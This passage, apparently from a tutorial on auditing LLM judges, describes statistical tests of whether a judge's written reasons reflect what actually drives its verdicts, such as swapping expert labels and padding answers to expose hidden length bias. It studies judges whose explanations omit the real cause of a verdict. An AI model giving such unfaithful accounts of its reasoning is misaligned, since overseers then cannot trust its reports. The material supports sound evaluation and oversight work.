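The developer gives the judge 200 pairs of answers and says that an expert wrote answer A in each. Then they run the same pairs again, saying that an expert wrote answer B. The verdict changes on 30 pairs. The developer reads both explanations for each of these 30 and counts the pair as acknowledged if either explanation gives the expert label as a reason for the verdict. Merely mentioning the expert doesn't count.

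Suppose that none of the 30 pairs is acknowledged. If the judge's true acknowledgment rate were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^30. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

The 95% upper bound is about 10%, based on the 30 pairs in which the verdict changed. Counting all 200 pairs would lower the bound to 1.5%, but that figure would be falsely precise because the other 170 pairs had no changed verdict to explain.

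Some verdicts may also change by chance. To check, the developer runs 200 pairs twice with the same labels, and 6 verdicts change. That suggests the label caused about 24 of the 30 changes, and with 24 cases the bound rises to about 12%.

This result justifies giving no weight to a judge's failure to mention an expert label, since the label may still have decided the verdict. The result does not show that the reasons the judge did give were false or irrelevant, and it does not apply to length or any other cue. The changed verdicts are enough to detect the bias without an explanation.

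If the judge had acknowledged the label on 12 of the 30 pairs, the estimate would be 40%, with a 95% range of roughly 23% to 59%. The developer would then have to check how often the judge cites the label on the other 170 pairs. If it does so just as often, as Qwen3-235B did with some labels that hardly affected it, the acknowledgments don't help identify which verdicts the label affected.

#### Testing the reason the judge gave

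The second part of the audit tests the stated reasons. The developer removes the labels and picks 100 pairs where the judge's main reason is a specific fault in the losing answer. An editor corrects the fault without changing the answer's length or tone. In the boiling-water example, answer A would give low air pressure as the cause, still in one line. The editor also makes a control version, with a change of similar size that leaves the fault in place.

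Correcting the fault changes 45 verdicts, and the control edit changes 10. The difference is 35 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11. The developer can conclude that the faults the judge cited often affect its verdicts. But the edit changes the answer, not the rationale, so it doesn't show that writing the reason down affected the verdict. The fault may have determined the verdict while the judge was reading the answer, in which case the explanation would still be faithful.

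The 55 verdicts that did not change are harder to interpret. The judge may have had a second sufficient reason, as in the housing case, or it may have relied on something it never mentioned. The correction may also have made the answers equally good, and a judge that has to choose between equally good answers will often repeat its earlier choice. To tell these possibilities apart, the developer allows ties, shows the answers in both orders, and removes every difference that the explanation cites.

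Suppose the judge still prefers the same answer in 20 of the 55 pairs. In those 20, something outside the explanation was enough to decide the verdict. It could be a real merit or a bias. The developer suspects length, so the editor pads the losing answer with repetition until it is as long as the winner. If the padding reverses 14 of the 20 verdicts, and an equally large edit that leaves the length unchanged reverses almost none, length was probably the unstated cause in most of those 14. The developer has to test other possible causes for the remaining six, because this kind of audit can only detect causes that somebody thinks to test.
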